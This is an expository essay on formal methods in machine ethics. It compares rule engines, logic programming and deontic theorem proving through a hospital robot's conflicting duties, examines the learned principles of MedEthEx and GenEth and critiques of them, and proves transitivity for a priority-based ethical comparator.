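# Ad hoc and theorem-proved ethical reasoning in machines: what a proof guarantees and what is lost without one

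## What it takes for a program's ethical conclusion to follow from its rules

Machine ethics is the study of how computer programs can reason about ethical questions. Isaac Asimov published his three laws of robotics in 1942, and researchers began building programs that weigh actions against ethical principles around the turn of the century. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) use the philosopher James Moor's classification of machines. A fitness tracker has ethical effects, since it may improve its wearer's health, but it does no ethical reasoning. A lift whose doors reopen when they touch a passenger is implicitly ethical, because its designers decided in advance how it should behave. An explicitly ethical system uses some representation of right and wrong to choose an action while it runs. A full moral agent would also decide for itself what counts as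 right, and most experts hold that no existing computer does this to any meaningful extent. Machine ethics deals mainly with explicit systems. Because these are not full moral agents, the people who build and deploy them have to make sure that their reasoning is ethical, and so need a way to check it.

*Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2020) distinguishes two sources for the rules. A top-down system applies a theory of ethics that philosophers have already worked out, while a bottom-up system acquires its principles from experience or example cases. Either way, once the rules are in symbolic form, the program still has to use them and the facts to reach a verdict on a particular action.

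In an ad hoc reasoner, the verdict is whatever the code computes, using a procedure that a programmer wrote by hand for the task. The verdict may well be right, but nothing shows that it follows from the rules. In theorem-proved reasoning, each conclusion comes with a formal proof, a sequence of steps that starts from stated premises and uses only stated inference rules. A second program can therefore check every step without relying on the program that produced the proof. People still write ad hoc reasoners. In *Formal Raising*, Drechsler and Plump (2026) wrote their ethical reasoner in the programming language C, partly to show that the idea does not depend on any theorem prover.

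### A robot with two rules

Suppose a hospital robot hands out medicines at night and works from two rules.

- The pain rule: if a patient is in pain and a drug relieves pain, the robot must give the patient the drug.
- The allergy rule: if a patient is allergic to a drug, the robot must not give the patient that drug.

Mrs Hale is in pain. Ibuprofen relieves pain. Mrs Hale is allergic to ibuprofen.

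A common way to program such a robot is a first-match rule engine. The engine checks each rule's condition against the facts in order, carries out the first rule whose condition holds, and stops. The design is fast and gives a single answer. If the pain rule is at the top, the robot hands Mrs Hale the ibuprofen, because the engine never reaches the allergy rule. If the two rules are swapped, the robot withholds it. Neither run shows that the rules conflict.

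The hospital may want the allergy rule to rank above the pain rule, but that ranking is an ethical decision. It belongs among the stated premises, where a doctor can read it and object. In the first-match engine, the ranking is set by the order of lines in a file, which the programmer may have chosen arbitrarily.

### Entailment and proof

Premises entail a conclusion if the conclusion is true in every situation where all the premises are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000) puts this in terms of interpretations, requiring that no interpretation make all the premises true and the conclusion false. An interpretation specifies what the sentences are about (such as particular patients and drugs) and which properties and relations hold among them. The allergy rule and the fact of Mrs Hale's allergy entail that the robot must not give her ibuprofen, whatever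 else is true in the ward.

A plausible conclusion is easily mistaken for an entailed one. Mr Okafor, for example, is not allergic to ibuprofen, but the allergy rule and this fact do not entail that the robot may give it to him. In one possible situation, he took the maximum daily dose an hour ago and the robot must therefore not give him more. Both premises are then true, but the conclusion is false. Logicians call such a situation a countermodel, and a single one is enough to refute a claim of entailment.

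The order of the premises does not affect what they entail, but the order of the rules can change what the first-match engine concludes, so the engine computes something other than entailment.

Nobody can inspect every possible situation, since there are infinitely many, so a proof replaces that inspection with a finite number of steps. A proof system consists of inference rules that operate on the form of sentences. The best known rule, modus ponens, derives "Q" from "if P then Q" and "P". The system is sound if it proves only what its premises entail. Logicians establish soundness by showing that no single rule can lead from truths to a falsehood, which means that no chain of rules can either. They do this once for the whole logic, and the result applies to every proof in it.

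Completeness is the converse of soundness. A complete system can prove everything its premises entail. Classical first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "or", "not", "if", "all" and "some", is both sound and complete. An incomplete system can miss a prohibition that follows from its rules. For example, a patient's file records an allergy to either ibuprofen or codeine, but no one established which. A hospital robot has a tablet that contains both, and the hospital forbids giving patients any tablet with an ingredient they are allergic to. A person would reason by cases that the tablet is forbidden whichever drug she is allergic to. A system with no inference rule for reasoning by cases may never reach that conclusion, although the premises entail it. It would have proved nothing false, but whether the robot gave her the tablet would depend on how it was programmed to act when it finds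 no prohibition.

None of this touches the truth of the premises. If a nurse ticked the wrong box and Mrs Hale has no allergy, the prover still derives that the robot must not give her ibuprofen, every step is still correct, and a woman in pain goes without relief for no reason. (Philosophers also call a single argument "sound" when it is valid and its premises are true. The soundness of a proof system carries no such promise.)

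### Permission because nothing forbids it

Many machine-ethics programs use logic programming, in which the programmer writes facts and if-then clauses and an engine searches them for an answer. Prolog is the classic language of this kind, and answer set programming is a later relative. As Dyoub and colleagues point out, people can read such rules easily, and the languages handle exceptions well, which suits ethical rules because most of them have exceptions. In Prolog the robot's rules might look like this, with `:-` for "if", a comma for "and", and `\+` for "not":

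```
required(P, D)  :- in_pain(P), relieves_pain(D).
forbidden(P, D) :- allergic(P, D).
permitted(P, D) :- \+ forbidden(P, D).
```

This time Mrs Hale's allergy is on a paper form that nobody has typed in yet. The robot's control program queries `permitted(hale, ibuprofen)`. The engine searches for a proof of `forbidden(hale, ibuprofen)`, which requires an allergy on file. There is none, so the proof fails and the engine returns that the drug is permitted.

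The "not" in the third clause therefore stands for negation as failure, which means that the engine counts a statement as false when every attempt to prove it has failed. Dyoub and colleagues describe the corresponding "not" of answer set programming as marking a condition that the program can safely assume to be false. In ordinary logic, though, inferring falsehood from a failed proof is invalid, because a patient may have an allergy that the file doesn't record.

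*Negation as Failure* (Clark, 1978) showed that every negative conclusion the engine reaches in this way can also be derived from what Clark called the completed database, in which each "if" becomes "if and only if" and the list of known facts is treated as complete. The permission to give Mrs Hale ibuprofen therefore follows from her file together with two further premises, that the file lists all her allergies and that an allergy is the only reason ever to withhold a drug. No one in the hospital asserted either premise, and a night nurse would want to know that the robot's conclusion depended on them. Assuming that the list is complete is harmless for an airline timetable, since if it shows no flight at noon there is none, but medical records are rarely that complete.

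In classical logic, adding premises never removes a conclusion that already followed. Negation as failure lacks this guarantee, so a program that permits a drug because no allergy is recorded will stop permitting it when a nurse enters the allergy. This can be useful for rules with exceptions. Defeasible logics deliberately give up the classical guarantee so that a rule holds only until an exception or a stronger rule defeats it.

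Entering the allergy does not expose the underlying problem. The engine now answers yes both when asked whether the ibuprofen is required and when asked whether it is forbidden. It reports no conflict because its clauses only produce positive statements, and nothing connects `required` with `forbidden`. An author who foresees the problem can add that connection. Answer set programming allows constraints, which state that certain things must never hold together, and a program has no answer set if its constraints cannot be met. Blackson (2019), in *Prohibitions in Machines Ethics*, similarly writes prohibitions as conditionals that end in "then false", so that any plan leading to the forbidden outcome is ruled out. Both methods work for the conflicts that someone anticipated.

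### Two duties and a contradiction

To catch the clash in general, the logic needs to represent what "must" means. Deontic logic does this with an obligation operator, written here as O. O(give) means that it ought to be the case that the robot gives Mrs Hale ibuprofen. The other ethical notions are defined in terms of obligation. An act is forbidden if its omission is obligatory, O(not give), and permitted if it is not forbidden. Blackson points out that in ordinary English, too, any one of "right", "wrong" and "obligatory" can be used to define the other two.

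The usual starting point, standard deontic logic, adds little to the classical apparatus. As Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006), in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, set it out, it takes over all the tautologies of propositional logic and modus ponens, and it has one further inference rule, which turns a proved P into O(P). That rule concerns theorems only. It does not license the step from "the robot is giving the drug" to "the robot ought to". There are two special axioms:

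- If O(P implies Q), then O(P) implies O(Q).
- If O(P), then not O(not P).

By the second of these, nothing is both obligatory and forbidden. A theorem prover, a program that searches for formal proofs, can now take the robot's two rules and the three facts, with the allergy on file, and derive the following.

1. O(give), from the pain rule and the facts that Mrs Hale is in pain and ibuprofen relieves pain.
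2. O(not give), from the allergy rule and the fact of her allergy.
3. Not O(not give), from line 1 and the second axiom.

Lines 2 and 3 contradict each other. The first-match engine did not detect this because it stopped early, and the Prolog-style engine did not detect it because it treated obligation and prohibition as unrelated. The proof lists the premises it used, so the hospital knows which ones to check.

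A prover can find the fault before the allergic patient arrives. The two rules and the axiom alone imply that no patient in pain is allergic to any drug that relieves pain. This claim about human immune systems, derived from a hospital's code of conduct, is clearly false, so something in the rules must be wrong.

Whether the rules contradict each other depends on the logic chosen, including whether it has the second axiom. Some philosophers believe that a person can face two real duties and be unable to meet both, and a logic without the axiom could accept lines 1 and 2 together. Standard deontic logic has other difficulties, the best known being Roderick Chisholm's 1963 paradox about duties that arise when someone has failed to meet an earlier one.

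A set of premises is consistent if no contradiction follows from it. In classical logic, every statement in the language follows from an inconsistent set. William of Soissons is said to have found the argument for this in the twelfth century, and it applies to the ward example. Line 2 is O(not give). If that is true, then so is the weaker statement "O(not give), or the robot may switch off the ventilator in bed nine". Line 3 rules out the first half, so the robot may switch off the ventilator in bed nine. A proof checker would accept this argument because it only confirms that every step obeys the rules, and every step does. The same method also proves that the robot may not switch off the ventilator.

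Logicians call this explosion. A proof from inconsistent rules is worthless because such rules prove everything, and so give no reason to prefer one action to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) describes the practical problem. Large stores of information commonly contain contradictions, through data entry errors or the merging of several sources, and a reasoning program can then return spurious answers to unrelated questions. Paraconsistent logics prevent a contradiction from proving everything, but they do not settle what to do about Mrs Hale.

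A prover does not report a contradiction in its premises unless it is set to look for one. Asked whether the original rules require the robot to give the ibuprofen, it may find the one-line proof, return yes and stop. It may also return yes to the opposite question. Someone has to check consistency separately, either by having the prover search for a contradiction or by using a model finder, a program that tries to construct a situation in which all the premises are true. If such a situation exists, a sound system cannot derive a contradiction from the premises.

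These searches are sure to end only if the logic is decidable, meaning that some procedure always stops with a correct yes or no on whether a conclusion follows. Propositional logic, which has no "all" or "some", is decidable because a program can check all 2ⁿ combinations of true and false for n elementary statements. In first-order logic, which is undecidable, a complete search will eventually find a proof if there is one but may run forever if there is none. There is also no general test for whether a set of first-order rules contains a contradiction. The designers of a bedside robot that uses first-order logic therefore have to decide in advance how it should treat a timeout. They can avoid the problem by using a decidable logic. A ward with a fixed list of patients and drugs can often be described in propositional logic, and Bringsjord and colleagues chose a decidable deontic logic for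 their hospital robots.

The hospital can repair its rules by adding a condition to the pain rule, so that the robot must give the drug if the patient is in pain, the drug relieves pain *and the patient is not allergic to it*. The rules are now consistent with Mrs Hale's case, and the prover derives that she must not have ibuprofen. But suppose again that her allergy is recorded only on the paper form. The prover can no longer show that the drug is obligatory, because that would require a proof that she is not allergic. It cannot show that the drug is permitted either, and a model finder can produce the countermodel, a ward in which she is allergic. The Prolog-style engine, given the same information, returns "permitted". Requiring a proof also has a drawback, because a robot that acts only on a proof of permission, as Bringsjord and colleagues proposed, will leave some patients in pain while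 it waits for someone to complete a form.

### Proof, model checking and testing

A developer who keeps the hand-written engine can still gain assurance by verifying it from outside, which means showing that it meets its specification, the precise statement of what it must do. Dennis and Fisher distinguish two formal ways to do this. Where neither is feasible, developers can use less formal methods such as testing.

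In deductive verification, the developer describes the system in logic and proves that the description implies the required property. The proof can cover infinitely many cases (every patient, drug and dose), but writing it usually takes expert labour.

A model checker examines everything that a finite model of a system can do. The first-match engine's behaviour depends on three yes-or-no facts: whether the patient is in pain, whether the drug relieves pain and whether the patient is allergic to it. That makes eight cases. With the original pain rule first, the property that the robot never gives a drug to an allergic patient holds in seven cases. It fails in the eighth, where all three answers are yes, and the model checker returns that case as a counterexample. If the rules are swapped, this property holds in all eight cases, but a second property, that a patient in pain always gets a drug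 that relieves it, fails in the same case as before. Neither order satisfies both properties, which shows that the rules conflict without anyone having to read the code. The method is automatic, but thirty yes-or-no facts already make about a billion cases, and real systems also change state over time.

Testing runs the system only on selected cases, so a tester who picks four of the eight at random has an even chance of missing the bad one. Bringsjord and colleagues object to testing on principle, because a system can succeed in every trial so far and still fail the next. They are right, and the argument is strong where a mistake can kill. Tests are still useful because they exercise the real program on a real machine, including parts that the logical description left out.

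All three methods check the system against a specification, but the specification may be wrong. Validation is the separate job of showing that the specification describes what was wanted. Dennis and Fisher distinguish between asking whether the developers have implemented the system correctly and asking whether they have implemented the correct system. For example, a robot with its arm unplugged satisfies the property "never gives a drug to an allergic patient" because it cannot give a drug to anyone. Blackson observes more generally that a machine that never acts never acts wrongly, so a list of prohibitions cannot cover everything people want from it.

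Validation is harder in ethics than in most engineering because some dilemmas have no agreed right answer to put in the specification. One response is to write the values out explicitly and have the people concerned approve them. Dennis and Fisher argue that this is not enough, because people miss what their own rules imply. The two rules for Mrs Hale support their argument, since each looks fine when read alone. Developers can, however, check that the system chooses the right action in concrete scenarios where that action is not in dispute.

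### Four questions

Any system that draws ethical conclusions from rules invites the same four questions.

1. Do the conclusions follow from the premises? For the first-match engine they depend on line order. For the Prolog-style engine they follow only if the file is complete.
2. Does the code implement the logic? A sound logic on paper is no protection against a bug in the prover, which is why some proof assistants pass every step through a small trusted kernel.
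3. Are the rules the intended ones? The original pain rule made no exception for allergies, and no amount of correct reasoning would have added one.
4. Does the world model, the symbolic description of facts, actions and consequences, fit the world? Drechsler and Plump concede that a correct reasoner will still reach a wrong outcome if it works from wrongly predicted consequences. If the pharmacy stocks ibuprofen under a brand name that the robot's database does not link to ibuprofen, even a robot with the right rules and a flawless prover can hand Mrs Hale the tablet.

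## A medical adviser that learned its principle from example cases

The two rules for Mrs Hale conflicted because the hospital had not stated which one ranks higher. Sometimes nobody can state the ranking, even when doctors agree about each patient. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, tried to use machine learning to infer the general rule behind such agreement from the cases themselves. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes the resulting program, MedEthEx, which advises health workers on one type of dilemma.

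Their first program, Jeremy, applied the single principle that the right action is the one likely to bring the most pleasure overall. The user estimated how much pleasure or displeasure each action would cause each person, and how likely it was. Jeremy turned the estimates into numbers, multiplied and added them, and recommended the action with the highest total. The arithmetic was reliable, but the principle can make it right to kill one unimportant person to save five important ones, which most ethicists reject.

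The team turned instead to the philosopher W. D. Ross, who argued in 1930 that people have several prima facie duties, each binding unless a stronger duty overrides it. Ross relied on intuition to settle which duty is stronger in a given case. Anderson and colleagues objected that this lets people rationalise whatever they feel like doing, and they wanted a decision procedure. For medicine they drew on the four duties in Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*. MedEthEx uses three of them: nonmaleficence (avoiding harm), beneficence (doing good) and respect for the patient's autonomy. The team left the fourth, justice, for later.

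### A patient refuses an antibiotic

MedEthEx handles the dilemma a health worker faces when a competent adult patient refuses the treatment the worker recommended. The worker can accept the refusal as final or try again to change the patient's mind.

Each action gets a score for each duty. For nonmaleficence, +2 means the action will probably prevent severe harm, and −2 means it will probably lead to preventable severe harm. Beneficence works the same way for the patient's quality of life. For autonomy, trying again always scores −1. Accepting the patient's decision scores +2 if the worker believes it is fully autonomous and +1 if not. For a decision to be fully autonomous, the patient must understand the situation and be free of both outside pressure, such as from relatives or lack of money, and inner constraints, such as pain or irrational fear.

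In one published case, a man refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly cure his infection, because his long-standing religious beliefs forbid him to take medicines. Without it he will probably die.

| | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | −2 | −2 | +2 |
| Try again | +2 | +2 | −1 |
| Accept minus try again | −4 | −4 | +3 |

The principle that MedEthEx learned works on the differences in the bottom row. It ranks action A above action B if at least one of four clauses holds:

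1. A is at least 3 points better on autonomy.
2. A is at most 1 point worse on nonmaleficence, at most 3 worse on beneficence and at most 1 worse on autonomy.
3. A is at least 1 point better on nonmaleficence and at most 2 worse on autonomy.
4. A is at least 3 points better on beneficence and at most 2 worse on autonomy.

Accepting the refusal is 3 points better on autonomy than trying again, so the first clause holds and accepting ranks higher. No clause ranks trying again above accepting, because none allows an option to be 3 points worse on autonomy. The program therefore advises the worker to accept the refusal, although the man will probably die.

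Now suppose he has no religious objection and refuses because he has heard a false rumour about the drug. Accepting his refusal then scores only +1 on autonomy. Trying again is 4 points better on nonmaleficence and only 2 worse on autonomy, so the third clause holds and the advice changes to trying again.

MedEthEx applies the four clauses by resolution, a standard method of automatic theorem proving. This last step is a deduction, because the verdict follows logically from the scores and the clauses. The clauses themselves were learned from example cases.

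### What four cases can settle

MedEthEx learned its clauses through inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning that produces if-then rules from positive and negative examples. Each positive example is a pair of actions with the better one first, and swapping the two gives a negative example. The learner begins with a principle so general that it ranks every action above every other. It then adds conditions until every positive example satisfies the principle and no negative example does.

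The scales allow 18 cases of the dilemma, since there are three levels of harm, three of benefit, and a decision that is either fully autonomous or not. The team trained the program on four of these cases and their four negatives. The first was the man with the infection. In the second, a patient with a virus refuses medicine that would only ease some symptoms, because of false rumours that it is unsafe, and the right answer is to accept the refusal. In the third, a patient with incurable cancer has convinced himself that he is free of it and refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months. In the fourth, a man refuses simple surgery to remove a large growth from his face, and his doctor believes that depression has made him give up. The right answer in the third and fourth cases is to try again.

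For a fully autonomous refusal, the learned principle always advises acceptance. For the other nine cases it gives these answers, with the training cases marked by an asterisk:

| | No benefit lost | Some benefit lost | Large benefit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harm from refusing | Accept | Accept* | Try again* |
| Some harm | Try again | Try again* | Try again |
| Severe harm | Try again | Try again | Try again |

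As Anderson and colleagues word the principle, a health worker should challenge a decision that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would violate nonmaleficence to any degree or severely violate beneficence. The rule is sensible, and anyone can check by hand that its four clauses give exactly one verdict for each of the 18 cases.

The learning step guarantees that the principle covers all the positive training examples, which the team call completeness, and none of the negative ones, which they call consistency. Both words have wider meanings in logic. The guarantee applies only to the eight training examples, which do not determine the answers in the other 14 cases.

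The four training cases do not entail the learned principle, because a rival rule that also gets all four right is a countermodel. Under the rival rule, when a refusal is not fully autonomous, the worker adds the level of harm (0, 1 or 2) to the level of lost benefit (0, 1 or 2) and tries again if the sum is at least 2. The two rules differ only when a refusal would cause some harm but no loss of benefit. For example, a woman might turn down a preventive medicine because of a rumour, when the medicine would spare her some harm later but not improve her present quality of life. The worker should try again under MedEthEx's principle but accept her refusal under the rival rule.

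The difference matters because Anderson and colleagues present the principle as support for Ross's view that nonmaleficence carries more weight than beneficence. The rival rule gives the two duties equal weight and fits the training cases just as well. The extra weight on nonmaleficence came from how the learner generalises, which, the team say, favours clauses that restrict as few duties as possible. Only an ethicist's verdict on the woman's case can decide between the two rules. The team had verdicts for all 18 cases, so they had grounds to prefer their rule, but those grounds were not part of the learning. They also describe some of what the clauses cover as "somewhat speculative" and would revise a clause if a counterexample turned up.

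A change in the scoring can also reverse the advice. If the virus patient's doctor rates the relief of symptoms as a significant improvement instead of a slight one, the lost benefit moves up one level and the program advises trying again. MedEthEx calculates the scores from the user's answers to a series of questions, which the team wrote using what ethicists told them about each duty, and no proof covers the step from answers to scores.

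The principle also cannot take into account a duty that has no score. For example, a doctor who spends another half hour persuading one patient may be unfair to others who are waiting. None of the clauses includes justice, so the principle treats two actions that differ only in fairness as equal.

### A principle for assisted driving

GenEth, the successor to MedEthEx, starts from cases instead of a fixed list of duties. In *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, Anderson and Anderson (2015) explain that an ethicist enters cases from any field, names the features that matter in each and says which action is better. GenEth then infers whether each feature should be maximised or minimised. If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, it reports a contradiction, and the ethicist can add a feature that distinguishes the cases or widen the scale. This is a useful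 check on the examples, but it cannot show that one of the verdicts was a mistake, and a determined user could always invent a feature to keep both.

One of its principles concerns a car that can take over from its driver. Anderson and Anderson give six training cases, scored on preventing collisions, staying in lane, respecting the driver's autonomy, keeping to the speed limit and preventing imminent harm to people. The learned principle has five clauses and fits all six cases. Under one clause, an action is better than another if it scores at least 1 point higher on staying in lane, regardless of how the actions score on anything else. Another clause applies the same rule to preventing collisions.

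In the first training case there is an object ahead, the driver has moved into a clear lane, and the car should leave the driver in control. If instead the driver does not react and the car would have to steer into the clear lane itself, taking control scores +1 on preventing a collision and −1 on staying in lane, while leaving the driver alone scores −1 and +1. Taking control is then better under the collision clause, and leaving the driver alone is better under the lane clause. When a principle ranks each of two actions above the other, GenEth treats them as equally good, so the car may either steer round the object or drive into it. The same is true if the object is replaced with a pedestrian, because the lane clause applies whatever the harm.

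Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that a principle drawn from so few cases will not cover everything expected of such a car, and they think more cases will refine it. A seventh case like this one would force the learner to change the lane clause, but someone has to think of the case first. Since the scores are small whole numbers, a program could also search for every pair of actions where the clauses prefer each action to the other, and show the list to an ethicist.

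The Andersons also put a learned principle into a Nao, a small humanoid robot, which used it to decide when to remind a patient to take medicine. An overseer entered the greatest harm that could come from missing a dose and how many hours that harm would take to occur, and the robot raised the scores as time passed. The Andersons believe it was the first robot to choose its actions by an ethical principle.

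### Comparing GenEth with five ethicists

To validate GenEth's principles, Anderson and Anderson gave five ethicists what they call an Ethical Turing Test, after Alan Turing's proposal for judging whether a machine is intelligent. The ethicists each answered 28 multiple-choice questions about four kinds of dilemma: reminding patients to take medicine, reconsidering a refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The Andersons then counted how often the answers matched GenEth's.

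The five ethicists' answers matched GenEth's in 123 of 140 instances, or about 88 per cent. One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the system every time. The other four disagreed on three, three, four and seven questions. Without the project's ethicist, the rate is 95 out of 112, or 85 per cent. A majority of the five never disagreed with GenEth on any question.

About 60 per cent of the questions came from the training cases. GenEth's answers to those were bound to match the verdicts it had learned from, so those questions test whether other ethicists share the verdicts, not how well the principle generalises. For assisted driving, six of the eight questions were training cases. The two new ones concerned a driver slightly over the speed limit and a driver braking for a bale of hay, and neither would have revealed the problem with the lane clause.

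Disagreement was greatest over refused treatment, the MedEthEx dilemma. The team had taken that system's correct answers from a book by Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from the project's ethicist, whose views, they wrote, reflected a general consensus. The later test suggests that the consensus was weaker than they had assumed, although a majority still sided with the system on every question. Anderson and Anderson reply that few people would put an autonomous system in charge of such a sensitive decision anyway. They also think that rewording the questions to bring out the ethical features would raise the agreement. It might, but a test also needs to check whether an ethicist who reads an ordinary description of the case would pick out the same features.

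Even a higher rate of agreement would cover only the 28 questions asked, whereas a proof would cover every combination of scores. Nor would it be an estimate of how often GenEth would be right in use, because the questions were not a random sample of the situations that nurses and drivers meet. But no proof could show that a patient's religious refusal ought to outweigh his life. That is a premise, and asking people who have thought hard about such cases is a reasonable way to test it.

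### Hooker and Kim's objection

*Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* (Hooker and Kim, 2018) argued that machine ethics should not start from ethicists' intuitions. An intuition is not an argument, and experiments have found that irrelevant details can sway people's moral intuitions. A main reason for building autonomous cars is that human error causes accidents, so it would be odd to build human error into the cars' ethics. Learning from ethicists' intuitions also gives no guidance where ethicists disagree.

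Their evidence about professional ethicists was indirect. As they admit in a footnote, the survey they cite compares ethicists' beliefs with their behaviour and does not examine their intuitions. *Taking Principles Seriously* (Kim, Hooker and Donaldson, 2021) cites further studies and concludes that professional ethicists' judgements are as vulnerable to bias and irrelevant factors as anyone else's.

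Before this exchange, the Andersons had explained why they start from agreed cases. They argued that all single-principle theories have exceptions, as Jeremy's did, and that people recognise the exceptions by looking at particular cases. The Andersons therefore follow John Rawls in drawing a principle from cases and then correcting it against new ones. They hold that ethicists agree about many particular dilemmas, and that people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat one another. They would not let a machine decide where ethicists disagree.

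Requiring agreement among ethicists filters out one ethicist's peculiar opinion, but not a bias they all share. Hooker and Kim reply to the last point that a machine may be unable to avoid deciding, since doing nothing is also a choice. That is true of a car about to hit something, but it is less persuasive for MedEthEx, which can leave the decision to the doctor.

They also object to the way the Andersons turn autonomy into a number. Suppose a company could benefit ten thousand people by giving false testimony that sends an innocent manager to prison. They argue that the system would need to score the violation of her autonomy at −10,001 to forbid this, but only at −2 if one person benefited. This assumes that the system adds up the scores, which MedEthEx does not do. Under its first clause, an action with a 3-point advantage on autonomy is preferred, however much benefit the alternative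 offers. Anderson and colleagues rejected simple weights because they cannot express relations of this kind. But the clause comes from one training case about a religious patient, and different examples could have produced a principle that favors the false testimony.

### Deriving principles from reasons

Hooker and Kim's alternative starts from the idea that an action, unlike a mere movement, is something a person does for reasons. An action therefore has the form "if these conditions hold, do this", which they call an action plan. If reasons justify an action for one person, they must justify it for anyone else they apply to. Hooker and Kim derive three tests from this.

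The first is generalisation. Suppose I steal a watch from an open display because I want one and can get away with it. If everyone with those reasons did the same, the shop would lock up its watches and I could no longer get away with it. My reasons would defeat themselves. In symbols, a plan to do A under conditions C passes only if

◇P( C(a) ∧ A(a) ∧ ∀x (C(x) ⇒ A(x)) )

Here *a* is the agent, P means "it is physically possible that" and ◇ means "the agent can rationally believe that". The formula requires that the agent can rationally believe it possible to carry out the plan, with the reasons for it still holding, while everyone else follows the same plan.

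The conditions in a plan must be the agent's real reasons, stated as generally as possible. An ambulance driver who uses the siren to reach a meeting with his boss might claim that his plan covers only meetings with his boss in heavy traffic. Such meetings are so rare that the siren would still work if every driver used it for them. But if he would also use the siren to collect his children, his real reason is that he is late for something important, and that plan fails because the siren would stop working if every driver followed it.

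The second test, joint autonomy, rules out a plan if the agent is rationally bound to believe that it interferes with other people's action plans. Pulling someone back from an empty road fails this test, but pulling her out of the path of a car passes because she planned to cross only if no cars were coming. The third test requires the agent to choose, from the actions that pass the first two, one that the agent can rationally believe produces at least as much utility as any of the others.

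The two methods give different answers in one of the Andersons' own cases, where the system must decide whether to notify the overseer that a patient has declined to take a medicine on time. The medicine would make her slightly more comfortable. In Hooker and Kim's account of the Andersons' scoring, notifying gets 0 for nonmaleficence, +1 for beneficence and −2 for autonomy, while not notifying gets 0, −1 and +2, so the verdict is not to notify. Hooker and Kim reply that notifying does not violate her autonomy at all. She may prefer that the overseer not know, but a preference is not an action plan, and notifying doesn't prevent anything she planned to do. Since notifying also brings more benefit, their tests favour it. If the institution withdraws privileges from patients who refuse their medicine, notifying would interfere with her plans, and the system may then do it only if she has given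 informed consent.

Many patients would disagree and feel that a machine that reported them over a minor comfort had overridden their wishes. Hooker and Kim would call that an intuition. But their own verdict depends on counting only interference with planned actions as a violation, and they don't analyse "interference", assuming it is clear enough for practical purposes.

Their tests also fall short of theorem-proved reasoning. A person still has to identify the agent's real reasons and judge what it would be rational to believe, for example about how shops would respond to widespread theft. Kim and colleagues suggest that machine learning could supply some of these facts. They also say they borrow the notation of modal logic without defining a deductive system. A theorem prover needs inference rules, so it could not derive a verdict from the formulas as they stand.

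## A hand-written program that ranks actions by priority

MedEthEx had to learn how its duties rank because nobody had stated the ranking. In Drechsler and Plump's C program, the designers declare it. The program takes two actions, works out which ethical properties each would violate, and ranks higher the one that does better at the highest priority where they differ. It is an ad hoc reasoner, but small enough that someone could verify the whole comparison.

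The program is part of a larger plan. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025) proposed giving language models their values during pre-training, when they absorb most of their patterns of reasoning, instead of imposing them afterwards. Formal Raising would add machine-checkable properties to that process. A program like this one could label training examples, or rank a model's candidate actions and remove some of them before the model acts.

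### Comparing two actions

Each property has a violation predicate, which is 1 if an action violates the property and 0 otherwise. Each also has a priority number, and designers can mark a property as hard. For each action, the program counts the violated properties at every priority level. It then compares two actions as follows.

1. If one action violates a hard property and the other violates none, the other wins.
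2. Otherwise the program starts at the highest priority and works down. At the first level where the counts differ, the action with fewer violations wins.
3. If the counts are the same at every level, the program reports that its properties do not determine a choice.

Drechsler and Plump's first conflict sets life against truthfulness. Suppose a violent man asks a household assistant where his former partner is staying. With the priorities from their sample specification, the two possible answers look like this:

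| Property | Priority | Tell him | Lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never endanger human life | 100 | 1 | 0 |
| Never lie deliberately | 50 | 0 | 1 |
| Never disclose private information | 40 | 1 | 0 |

The counts differ at level 100, so the assistant should lie. Nobody had to write an exception for lying to save a life, because it results from comparing the two answers. The numbers only set an order, so the verdict would be the same with 3, 2 and 1. Drechsler and Plump stress that priority 100 is not twice as valuable as priority 50.

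The verdict depends on which actions the program receives. If the assistant can refuse to answer without putting the woman at risk, refusing violates none of the three properties and ranks above both alternatives. If the part of the system that proposes actions never proposes a refusal, the program recommends an unnecessary lie.

### Why the ranking cannot run in a circle

With three or more candidates, the comparison has to be transitive: if A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C. Otherwise, a program that goes through the candidates and keeps the best so far could pick a different winner depending on their order, just as the first-match engine's result depends on the order of its lines.

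The procedure is provably transitive because it ranks actions in lexicographic order, the way a dictionary orders words. Each action corresponds to a list of numbers. The first is 1 if the action violates any hard property and 0 otherwise, and the rest are its counts from the highest priority level to the lowest. The program compares two lists by the first number that differs.

Suppose that A beats B and B beats C. At the first position where the three lists are not all the same, A's number is no higher than B's, and B's is no higher than C's, since otherwise B would have beaten A or C would have beaten B. The three numbers are not all equal, so A's is lower than C's, and A beats C. The argument works for any number of properties.

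Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, proved a more general result for self-driving cars. Each rule in a rulebook measures how badly an outcome violates it, and designers may leave some rules unranked against each other. The resulting relation "at least as good as" is always transitive. When the rules are ranked in a single line from most to least important, it is the lexicographic order. Designers can also merge rules of equal rank by adding up their violations, as Drechsler and Plump do with their counts.

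There is also a theoretical reason to choose this order. *Operators and Laws for Combining Preference Relations* proves that only the lexicographic rule combines preference relations in a way that meets certain natural conditions, similar to those the economist Kenneth Arrow proposed for combining people's preferences. The rule suits a specification whose priorities are ranked but not weighted, though the proof doesn't help decide which property should come first.

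A programmer can still lose transitivity while writing the code. C programmers often compare two whole numbers by subtracting one from the other, which goes wrong when the difference is too large for the computer to store. In *Out-of-bounds read & write in the glibc's qsort()*, the security company Qualys (2024) showed that such a comparison could make a widely used sorting function overwrite memory outside the list it was sorting. The overwrite required a very long list and a shortage of memory, and Qualys did not look for a real program that was vulnerable. Drechsler and Plump's counts are far too small to cause this error, but a proof about the procedure does not rule out other mistakes in the code.

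### Checking every case

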